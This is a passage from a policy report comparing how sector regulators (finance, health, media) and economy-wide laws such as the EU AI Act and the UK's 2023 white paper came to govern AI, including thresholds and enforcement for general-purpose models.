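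Three years later, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry and police ministries issued a broader rule, the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). It also covers generated text and images, and it goes well beyond Ofcom's powers over British broadcasters by placing duties on companies that supply the underlying technology, including duties to manage training data and regularly review their algorithms.

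China is therefore an unusual example of content regulation that extends to developers. The Cyberspace Administration has authority over the whole Chinese internet, so its remit looks more like an economy-wide regulator's than a broadcasting authority's. Its aim was to control what people see and hear online, and labelling synthetic videos does not prevent a model from helping someone grow a pathogen in a private conversation.

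### Binding rules and penalties came in a different order

South Korea's health regulator published the country's first AI guidance, but the privacy regulator imposed the first penalty. In April 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, the developer of a chatbot called Iruda, about 103 million won (roughly $93,000) for misusing personal data, including private messages the company had used to train the chatbot. The regulator acted under general data protection law, before the financial regulator had published any AI guideline.

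In South Korea, health again had binding rules before the wider economy did. The Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025, and the regulator issued guidelines on generative AI devices the same day, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025). The economy-wide AI Basic Act followed in January 2026. It postpones penalties for a year and caps fines at 30 million won, according to the law.asia chapter on Korea. Scatter Lab had paid more than three times that amount under the privacy law.

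South Korea's financial sector still relied on guidance after the general law, the AI Basic Act, took effect. The Financial Services Commission presented a new version of that guidance in June 2026, as described in its *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026). MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026) describes a voluntary framework with seven principles, including reliability, financial stability and security. Libatique reports in *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* that the regulator is considering binding rules. Korean lenders therefore faced a binding general law, under which loan decisions can count as high-impact AI, before any binding AI rule from their own regulator.

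Singapore's financial regulator has also stayed with guidance. In November 2025, seven years after the fairness principles, it proposed more detailed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) lists oversight by the firm, controls throughout a system's life, and the staff and skills needed to run it.

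In the United States, some of the earliest binding rules came from states. Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Colorado followed in 2021 with a law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Federal financial regulators used existing rules. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission applied its rules against misleading investors to fine two investment advisers a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

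A data protection authority took the most forceful early action against the developer of a general-purpose model. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. The regulator had power over OpenAI because the model used personal data. It had no mandate to address biological uplift or autonomy risk, and it would have had little basis to act against a model trained without any Italian's data.

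### Financial authorities wrote few rules specifically for AI

In a December 2024 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Crisanto and colleagues found that financial authorities had been less active than national authorities in developing AI-specific regulations. Among the authorities they examined, only Qatar's central bank and several American state insurance regulators had issued any. Singapore and Hong Kong had high-level principles, and the British authorities had explained how existing rules applied to AI.

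National governments had been more active. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Stanford count covering 128 countries, 32 of which passed a total of 148 AI-related bills between 2016 and 2023. They also cite an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, in which most respondents had no near-term plans for new rules on AI in finance.

Their explanation is that financial regulators' rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already addressed most of what general AI policies tend to call for: reliability, accountability, transparency and fairness. Many financial authorities also try to be technology-neutral, applying the same rule to a loan decision whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes it. A regulator with that policy has little reason to write a rule about AI until it finds a problem existing rules don't address.

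Qatar's central bank went further than most by requiring a human overseer of a high-risk system to have the tools and authority to intervene, for example through a stop button.

This finding is consistent with the early dates in the table, because a regulator can be the first to publish a page of principles and never turn them into a rule. But it weakens the idea that finance had a large body of AI law while other sectors had none. The study was selective. Crisanto and colleagues updated a 2021 review, looking mainly at newer guidance for banks and insurers from seven jurisdictions, and supplemented their reading with interviews. Their tally also seems to leave out AI clauses inside broader rules, such as China's 2018 article for asset managers. Their explanation applies best to risks that already worry financial supervisors, such as unfair credit models.

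### Health rules mostly treat AI as a medical device

In *Global AI Governance in Healthcare*, Chakraborty and Karhade (2024) compared 25 laws, regulations and guidance documents from 14 jurisdictions, covering developments up to May 2024. They searched government websites for documents and matched individual clauses to World Health Organization principles such as risk management, data quality, privacy and clinical validation.

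They found that governments mainly regulated AI in healthcare through their existing medical device frameworks, especially those for software. Many general AI policies named health as a priority but had no rules specific to it. Requirements under the same heading also varied a good deal. For risk management, Saudi Arabia emphasised a multidisciplinary team, Canada emphasised surveillance before and after sale, and Singapore and India had published technical guidance on controlling changes to a product. Egypt and Rwanda covered AI risk assessment more generally.

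The comparison supports the idea that health regulators already had a framework they could extend. It is weaker evidence of who acted first, because its 14 jurisdictions do not include South Korea or the United States, which published two of the earliest documents on AI devices. Chakraborty and Karhade also included draft policies, and matching clauses to principles does not show whether hospitals or manufacturers changed their behaviour.

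### American federal documents pay more attention to government and defence

In the United States, finance and health look much less prominent when the comparison covers the whole federal government. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The team, which includes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured how many documents mentioned each of 14 sectors, and what share of those covered the sector in detail, typically with several sentences on specific controls or duties.

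| Sector | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Share of mentions with detailed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Hung and colleagues then compared this coverage with ratings from 272 experts, who had scored each sector's vulnerability to 24 risks from 1 to 5. For each sector and risk, the researchers converted the rating to a number from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mentioned the sector. Experts gave finance the top rating for fraud and scams, for instance, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mentioned finance. If the rating were exactly 5, the difference would be 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. The researchers squared the 24 differences for each sector, averaged them and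 took the square root, so that large mismatches counted for more.

Finance had the widest mismatch on this measure. When the team also accounted for how detailed the coverage was, finance and health had the two widest mismatches. But the scores are only useful for ranking sectors. A document about fraud need not mention every industry that fraudsters target, so even very good legislation would leave a mismatch for most sectors. Hung and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that regulation is missing.

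The study's design makes finance and health appear less regulated than they are. Its collection leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, although much of American banking and medicine is regulated this way. It also leaves out the states, including the insurance regulators that the BIS study singled out for having AI-specific rules. It starts in 2020, so it omits the FDA's 2019 paper. The collection is therefore better evidence of where federal attention went than of which regulator acted first.

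The counts also have weaknesses. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after the wider project had compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. A major executive order counts the same as a narrow bill. Proposals also count the same as enacted laws, which matters because several of the enacted documents took more than a year to pass, one of them 664 days.

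The same dataset gives a rough idea of how often federal documents covered frontier risks. Of the 684 documents, 123 mentioned AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes weapons development, and 40 of those described measures in detail. Only 38 mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, the category closest to autonomy risk, and 10 did so in detail. These figures include bills that Congress had not passed, so even a detailed document may have placed no duty on a developer.

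## Why finance, health and media regulators moved first

When AI arrived, finance and health regulators already had powers over identifiable firms. Many of those firms were using AI or about to, and existing law covered most of the likely harms. Each of these facts could explain why the regulators issued guidance early. Public alarm over cases such as deepfakes could also explain it, as could companies' wish for clear rules or the fact that guidance is easier to produce than a statute.

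Banking and medicine both moved early, but each had most of these features at once, so their dates can't be used to tell the explanations apart. Sectors with only some of the features are more informative. Aviation, for example, has very strong regulators but made little early use of machine learning, while many employers used AI in hiring but needed no licence to do so. Such comparisons involve few cases and show only correlation, but they suggest that a regulator's powers better explain why its guidance had force than why it came early.

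### Standing powers over known firms

A financial supervisor that wants to publish something on AI already has a list of firms to send it to, staff who inspect those firms, and a statute that lets it act. A new AI agency would first have to acquire all three. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that nearly four in five of the public bodies working on AI existed before they took on that role.

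Older regulators often got their powers after disasters. Congress created the FDIC in 1933 after thousands of bank failures, and it expanded the FDA's powers over medical devices in 1976 after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that institutions become harder to replace as people invest in them and organise their work around them, a process political scientists call path dependence. By that logic, a government will usually find it easier to give an existing supervisor another task than to create a new one.

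Recent financial guidance on AI extends or replaces older guidance. The United Arab Emirates' central bank issued a note on AI in February 2026 that builds on guidelines four financial authorities published jointly in 2021, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *AI in Insurance* (2026). In December 2026 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued guidance on models, including AI, that replaced a 2002 chapter on credit risk models, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

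This shows that regulators built on what they had, but not that they would have moved more slowly without it. Schwab and colleagues propose reliance on borrowed institutions as a hypothesis for further research. Their study maps documents but does not examine why officials wrote them.

A regulator doesn't need licensing powers to publish early. Britain's data protection authority enforces a law but does not license the organisations it oversees, and it published before the country's health and financial authorities. Even press councils, many of which have no legal powers, can publish early. Finland's Council for Mass Media, a self-regulatory body, issued a statement on automated and personalised news in October 2019. The council treated the use of algorithms as an editorial decision and recommended telling readers about it.

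Like a bank supervisor, the Finnish council has a known membership, a code of conduct and a routine for ruling on complaints. That may be enough to produce early guidance, though it gives the council little power over a newsroom that ignores it. Finland also seems unusual. Indonesia's press council, for example, acted more than a year after the country's financial technology code came out.

### How guidance without legal force can bind

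The UAE central bank's guidance note of February 2026 shows how a supervisor can get firms to follow guidance. The note applies to all licensed financial institutions, according to the bank's announcement (CBUAE, 2026), but its principles are not legally binding. Out-Law's *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* explains that firms should keep an inventory of their AI models, test them periodically for bias and take responsibility for AI they buy from others.

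Under the note, a bank in Abu Dhabi that uses AI to refuse loan applications needs meaningful human oversight, because credit decisions count as high-impact. The note reserves full automation, with no human involved, for "low-risk, non-material processes".

The bank's compliance staff compare the note with the bank's systems and find the mismatch. They report it to the board because the note makes the board accountable for AI outcomes. The bank may not have broken any law at this point, so the board could decide to do nothing.

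At the next inspection, supervisors can ask for the model inventory, the bias tests and the name of whoever reviews refusals. The law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) advises institutions to expect the note to come up in supervisory discussions and assessments. A bank can reply that the note isn't law, but it will have to explain how its own arrangements protect customers. If supervisors find the explanation weak, they can ask for changes by a certain date and check them on a later visit.

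If the bank still refuses, the central bank has to rely on binding law, such as its Consumer Protection Regulation. The published note then shows what the central bank thinks fair treatment requires when AI makes the decision. The central bank can impose penalties and ultimately act on the bank's licence.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the base and loss of the licence at the top. Firms settle most disputes near the base because they know the regulator can escalate. Penalties in the middle also matter, because the threat of losing its licence is less believable for a bank so large that closing it would damage the economy.

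The legal basis of the guidance seems to matter less than the regulator's existing relationship with the firms. The Emirati note is based on consumer protection, while Schwab and colleagues found that Israeli guidance was based on money-laundering law and British guidance on operational resilience. In each case, the authority already supervised the firms it was writing to.

An Indian report on the same subject lacked this backing. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) set up a committee on AI in finance in December 2024 and published its report, FREE-AI, in August 2025. The RBI's press release said that the report contains 26 recommendations, but announced only that the RBI was placing it on its website. The RBI had not adopted the recommendations as its own expectations, so a bank that ignored them had little reason to fear questions about it. Schwab and colleagues found no enforceable provisions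 in the report, because it came from an advisory committee and not from the supervisor.

The RBI's guidance followed sixteen months later, on 3 December 2026, and cited the committee's report. Under the guidance, banks should arrange independent validation of models they buy, even if the supplier has certified them, and a board committee should approve high-risk models. A June draft said that no AI model should operate unless the bank could shut it down immediately, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The final guidance calls for controls that let people override, suspend or deactivate AI systems, and RBI inspectors can now ask to see those controls.

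There is less evidence on whether banks change their behaviour. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions in financial guidance are enforceable, but they class a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers. The finding therefore describes the regulators and is little evidence that banks comply. Their interviews provide more direct evidence of compliance, though from another sector. An expert on Chilean regulation said that companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one person's account, but it suggests that guidance can work outside finance.

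A supervisor can also choose not to use this leverage, as the American banking agencies did when they loosened their model guidance in 2026. The banks were still licensed and inspected, but the guidance lost much of its force.

### Early use and familiar harms

Crisanto and colleagues describe how banks and insurers used AI to detect fraud, answer customers and price risk long before ChatGPT. Supervisors therefore had existing uses of AI to address in their guidance. Hong Kong's bank regulator, for example, surveyed banks on their use of AI shortly before it published its principles in 2019.

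However, regulators didn't always wait for AI to be widely used. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) reports that 20.8% of the financial firms in Reserve Bank of India surveys were using or developing AI. More than six years earlier, India's securities regulator had issued a circular telling the firms it oversees to report their AI systems. The two regulators cover different firms, but the circular suggests that a regulator may act early partly to find out how much AI its firms are using.

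Medical regulators have less freedom to wait, because the first serious application for a new kind of device forces them to decide what evidence they want. South Korea's ministry approved its first AI device, which estimates bone age from X-rays, six months after publishing its guideline. In April 2018, by contrast, the US FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, a year before publishing its discussion paper.

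The harms were also familiar. A financial supervisor can address bad loans or unfair treatment of customers without a new mandate. Schwab and colleagues find a similar pattern in prohibitions on AI, which are most common where criminal law or online safety rules already provided a way to impose them.

### Seven American sectors compared

Comparing sectors within one country removes some of the differences between legal systems. For each sector, the table below lists the earliest identified US federal document on AI, or on automated driving for road vehicles. The judgements about early use are rough.

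| Sector | Federal authority's hold over firms | Use of AI before 2020 | Earliest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Safety standards and recalls, no approval before sale | Extensive road testing | September 2016: policy on automated vehicles |
| Medical devices | Review before sale for many products | Some authorised products | April 2019: discussion paper |
| Banking | Licence and inspection | Common | March 2021: request for information |
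| Employment | Complaints, investigations and lawsuits | Common among large employers | May 2022: guidance on disability discrimination |
| Education | Little control over schools | Limited | May 2023: report on teaching and learning |
| Broadcasting | Licence, but little power over content | Limited | July 2024: proposal on political advertising |
| Aviation | Approval of aircraft and their software | Rare in flight-critical systems | Mid-2024: safety roadmap |

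The order in which sectors regulated AI follows how early they used it more closely than how much power their regulators had. Aviation is the clearest example, because the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft type and a crash is an obvious harm, yet the agency's AI roadmap came about five years after the FDA's paper. Aviation standards call for developers to trace the behaviour of critical software back to written requirements. This is difficult with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data, so manufacturers had few such systems to submit.

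Europe fits this account less well. The EU's aviation safety agency published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, a month after the European Banking Authority's report and more than three years before the medicines agency's draft paper. Flight-critical AI was no more common in Europe, so the agency must have been preparing for future applications. Regulators can evidently move early on their own initiative, even when they lack products to regulate.

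Employers adopted AI early, and discrimination was a well-established harm, but hiring had no licensing system. American law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly investigates complaints, but applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The commission published AI guidance in 2022 and 2023 and removed it from its website in January 2025.

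States and cities passed binding rules on AI in hiring, but these could be weak without routine supervision. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the other 373 weren't necessarily breaking it. The researchers couldn't tell, but an inspector with the right to ask might have found out. Because banks are routinely supervised, non-binding guidance from their supervisor may well change more behaviour than the New York law.

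Education is different because public authorities often run the schools. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023, within weeks of its release, and lifted the block that May. Authorities therefore already had power over schools. Before 2023 they had less student use to respond to, and the main worries, cheating and lost learning, rarely involve a legal wrong by a product's maker. Schwab and colleagues recorded no education provisions in their twenty jurisdictions. This overstates the gap because education authorities had published guidance on classroom use and assessment, which fell below the study's threshold for severe harm.

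### Deepfakes and public alarm

Public alarm is a poor explanation for why finance and health regulators acted early. No AI scandal in banking forced Singapore to publish its principles in 2018, and South Korea issued its guideline on AI medical devices before it had approved any that could injure a patient.

Public outcry helps explain the rules on synthetic media. In late August 2019, a Chinese app called Zao, which let users put their own faces on film actors, became very popular and caused an outcry over privacy. China's industry ministry summoned the app's owner within days, and the rule on synthetic audio and video followed in November.

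The app probably affected when the rule was issued more than whether it was issued, since the internet regulator already had the power and a political reason to suppress false videos. Deepfakes also alarmed people in the United States that year, and state legislatures acted while the federal broadcasting regulator did not. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover faked ones, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video shortly before an election with intent to influence the result.

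When a case causes alarm, therefore, whichever body has the power to make rules seems to write narrow ones about that case. That body was a content regulator in China and a legislature in America.

### Companies' wish for certainty and the cost of guidance

Companies sometimes ask for rules. Google lobbied for Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars because it was testing them and wanted their legal status settled. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation that benefits them, for example by keeping out competitors.

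The evidence from financial guidance is thin. In *Experts welcome CBUAE’s guidelines on use of AI by financial institutions* (Reddy, 2026), experts say the clarity should help firms balance innovation with risk. But their approval after publication doesn't show that they prompted the guidelines, and firms have a reason to speak well of their supervisor. Better evidence would be a record of firms asking for guidance beforehand and the regulator changing its plans in response.

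Guidance usually comes before a statute because a regulator can publish a page of principles without finding parliamentary time or a majority. This doesn't explain why a bank supervisor would publish before an education ministry, since both can issue guidance easily. This explanation also applies mainly to short documents. The RBI's final guidance on model risk came about two years after a 2024 draft, and the FDA's guidance on devices that keep learning took even longer.

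### What the explanations predict for frontier developers

When general-purpose models spread in 2022 and 2023, their developers had no equivalent of a bank supervisor. They needed no licence to train a model and faced no routine inspections. Schwab and colleagues describe a more basic problem for most governments, which have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

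If guidance gets its force from a regulator's standing powers, then guidance for frontier developers should have had little force. No regulator routinely inspected these developers, so they could ignore a government's recommendations without having to answer for it later. A legislature would first have to establish ongoing oversight, for instance by requiring regular reports and giving an authority power to demand information and order changes. Until then, the strongest action should come from authorities that already had power over some part of a developer's business. The Italian data protection authority's early action against ChatGPT fits this prediction.

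Banks and hospitals adopted general-purpose models quickly, and their regulators could see the resulting products. This early use suggests that regulators gave AI plenty of attention but focused mostly on applications. They had much less reason to examine what the underlying model could do when other people used it.

Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more on loss of control, nearly three quarters of these in Emirati documents. Legal history might lead one to expect more rules on biological uplift than on autonomy. The law already recognises biological weapons as a harm, though it mostly puts duties on people who make weapons or handle dangerous pathogens. Autonomy risk has even less legal history, apart from rules such as those for stopping a runaway trading algorithm. The study is a weak test of this expectation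 because it leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have put some of their rules on weapons.

Frontier AI also had no disaster comparable to the Dalkon Shield. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and that by the time they are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Bank and device regulators partly avoided this problem because they had seen bad loans and faulty devices before AI. Nobody had seen a model help cause an epidemic. If legislatures need a disaster before they act, binding duties on developers will probably come late and deal mainly with whatever went wrong.

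If companies' wish for certainty drives regulation, a law could come before any disaster, but it should stay close to what leading developers already do. A developer that faces several different laws has reason to prefer a single one, especially if it already meets most of that law's requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. If legislators passed a demanding law before any serious harm and over developers' objections, that would count against both this explanation and the one that alarm drives regulation.

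## 2021 to 2024: economy-wide law against reliance on sector regulators

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law for the whole EU economy. Over the next three years Britain and the United States mostly relied on their existing regulators, and officials, companies and researchers argued over which approach was better. At first the debate was about software that screens job applicants or recognises faces, and frontier models hardly featured. ChatGPT was not released until nineteen months after the proposal.

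### The EU's first draft and models without a fixed use

The Commission sorted AI into four groups by use, according to a February 2023 description by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The law would ban a few uses, such as social scoring. Uses that threaten safety or rights, such as hiring and policing, would count as high-risk and face requirements before and after sale. Chatbots would face only transparency requirements, and most other uses would be subject only to voluntary measures.

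A product's group depends largely on its intended purpose, the same test that medical regulators apply to software. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so the company selling it has to document it, check the training data and provide for human oversight. But suppose a developer sells a language model with no stated use, and a recruitment firm builds a ranking tool on top of it. The model belongs to no group because it has no intended purpose. The firm's tool is high-risk, so the firm has to check training data it has never seen.

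Within months, EU governments took up this problem in the Council of the EU, where they negotiate laws. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed leaving such models out. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), states that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would trigger no duties. The text's examples, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, include speech recognition, translation and question answering. These look more like components for other products than a single model that can do all of them.

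Under the Slovenian text, whoever gave a general-purpose system a specific purpose would take on the provider's duties. The reason, according to a Council of the EU progress report from the same month, was that the original developer may have little or no influence over whether the finished product complies. That is true, but the firm building the product may have just as little influence over how the model behaves.

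Neither version would have covered the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, because no developer declares weapons work as its model's intended purpose and the high-risk list consisted of ordinary uses such as hiring and credit. The Slovenian text also excluded national security from the law.

### How models themselves came into the Act

The Council of the EU was drafting requirements for general-purpose AI months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although people often say the chatbot forced the EU to add such systems to its law. France took over the Council chair in January 2022 and reversed Slovenia's position. By May, governments were discussing a French text that set requirements for these systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council adopted its full position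 on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, too late for the chatbot to have shaped it.

That position postponed the difficult question of how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would decide after an impact assessment (Technology's Legal Edge, *A new approach to regulating AI*, 2022). The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected even to this, arguing that broad regulation of general-purpose AI was inconsistent with a law based on the risk of each use.

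After ChatGPT's release, EU lawmakers shifted their focus from systems that might end up in a high-risk product to the models underneath them. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The position gave foundation models their own article rather than treating them as high-risk by default, according to the law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). Developers would have to assess and reduce a model's risks and register it before release, however it was later used (Linklaters' *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption*).

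The plan nearly failed in November 2023. France wanted "regulated self-regulation" for foundation models, and Germany and Italy had backed the French position in a joint paper, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. France and Germany each had a young developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that, a few days before the final talks, all three governments still opposed the compromise proposed by Spain, which now chaired the Council.

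The compromise, which the Council of the EU circulated on 28 November 2023, gave all developers of general-purpose models what Spain called "very limited obligations", such as evaluating and documenting the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They could show compliance by following a code of practice, so the three governments got part of what they wanted. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

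In the November draft, a model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The final Act lowered that threshold to 10^25. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is below the November threshold but above the final one, so the final Act puts the model in the top class by default.

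*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the result a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. But the November draft's definition of a general-purpose model excluded research, development and prototyping before release, and the final Act has a similar exclusion. The excluded period includes a developer's own tests, during which an agent could escape and do damage.

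### Sector authorities inside the EU Act

The Act is usually cited as the main example of economy-wide regulation, but an article in a 2025 special issue of the Network Law Review stresses that it relies heavily on sector authorities for enforcement. Ministers had asked for something like this as early as October 2021, when they supported a law for the whole economy but wanted it to take account of differences between sectors. Many delegations also worried that firms would face conflicting duties under the new law and existing ones.

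The European Commission's *Article 74* makes the national financial supervisor responsible for enforcing the Act on a bank's high-risk AI. This covers only AI directly connected with the bank's financial services, and a government may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, existing sector procedures replace some of the Act's own for certain products already under EU safety law, if they give equivalent protection. These products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, partly to stop sector supervision from producing inconsistent interpretations, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex.

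General-purpose models came under a new central body instead, the Commission's AI Office. In its note, Spain described the office as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models. If a bank builds a loan tool on a general-purpose model, the financial supervisor oversees the tool and the AI Office oversees the model.

The division makes sense, but information can get lost between the developer and the firm using the AI. Problems usually appear at that firm, but often only the developer can fix them. The Network Law Review article warns that the risk could go unaddressed even if every company in the chain met its own obligations.

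### Britain's 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in which it chose not to write a new statute. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI within their own remits. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, list them:

- safety, security and robustness
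- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The regulators got no new statutory powers and only limited extra resources, but the government planned a central function to monitor risks across the economy.

The government wanted to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. It thought, for example, that a chatbot handling customer requests for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Each regulator would translate the principles into its existing rules. The FCA already understands redress as a complaints procedure and an ombudsman, and the MHRA already understands safety in terms of evidence about a device.

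Language models were the difficult case here too. The government acknowledged in the white paper that they were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. Its main answer was central monitoring, which might reveal a gap but could not make a developer fix it. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise and asked them to publish their plans for AI, but neither step changed any regulator's remit. Smakman and Davies conclude that in most sectors developers and deployers had few legal requirements or incentives to make sure their systems were safe before use. By the time they wrote, a new Labour government had promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models.

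### American agencies and their existing powers

The United States reached a similar position with less planning. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration each issued general principles on AI for federal agencies to apply in their own fields. The Carnegie Endowment warned that without money and pressure behind them, such principles might produce no binding regulation.

Agencies still had real powers. In April 2023 four of them, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), jointly declared that existing law applied to automated systems. That December the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC used its long-standing authority over unfair business practices and did not need an AI statute.

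Sector regulators can use existing law to govern AI only if courts accept that old statutes cover the new technology. For forty years, American courts had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, advised that any new AI agency would need explicit authority from Congress to reduce the risk of losing in court. That risk also weakens the case for managing without a new statute, because an agency that stretches an old law to cover a model developer is now more likely to lose.

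The federal government made one exception for frontier models. An October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AI Now pointed out that this threshold was just above the compute used to train the largest model then in use, so the requirement covered no existing system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The case for relying on sector regulators

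The best argument for sector regulators is that they know what a good result looks like in their field. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but the right measure of accuracy differs between a tumour detector and a credit score. The Network Law Review article makes the same point about explanations. A doctor may be able to use an explanation to catch bad advice, but a self-driving car has to react before anyone could read one. A uniform requirement would be too strict in some fields and too lenient in others.

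Supporters of an economy-wide law can reply that its details need not be uniform, since standards bodies and sector authorities can fill them in. The Carnegie Endowment argued that neither approach works alone. Even China, which wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, used a single registry to collect information about algorithms under both. An economy-wide law also provides some protection in sectors where an overstretched regulator has not yet addressed AI.

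Sector regulators can also act faster, at least when they issue guidance. The EU Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and negotiators had to redesign part of it. But fast guidance helps only with firms that a regulator already supervises.

There is also a good argument for regulating outcomes regardless of the technology that produces them. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and possibly equal or greater risks, but the rules didn't cover them.

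A compute threshold could fail in the same way, because a developer may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute. The Network Law Review article cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose reported performance cast doubt on how much compute a highly capable model needs. A threshold can also cover harmless work, such as a large climate model. Legislators can lower a threshold or add other criteria, as the EU did, but they will probably do so after the threshold has already failed.

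Outcome-based rules have a weakness of their own: they apply only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for an engineered pathogen.

Finally, a new regulator would duplicate work. AI Now notes that US agencies already cover particular applications of AI, so Congress would have to define the new body's boundaries and perhaps move staff and duties to it. BusinessEurope complained that the EU's high-risk categories overlapped with existing product safety law. These objections are strong against a second regulator for medical devices, but much weaker against giving someone a job that nobody has, such as checking whether a model helps people make weapons.

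### The argument that general-purpose models make poor targets

Wang and colleagues make the most developed case for relying on sector regulators. They point to the lack of a shared regulatory goal and to two practical difficulties.

The first concerns evaluation. With no single task to check, evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results may be a poor guide to how the model, once adapted, performs in a particular hospital or office. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it would have made developers assess whether a model could cause or enable critical harm without knowing how people would use it.

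The other difficulty is legal responsibility, which usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. Courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since a few large companies control the models everyone else relies on. But they expect courts to struggle to determine who caused a harm once several firms have modified the same model.

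They then make an exception that matters a great deal for frontier risks. Regulators may target the technology itself if three conditions hold:

1. Rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of targeting the technology outweigh the harms.

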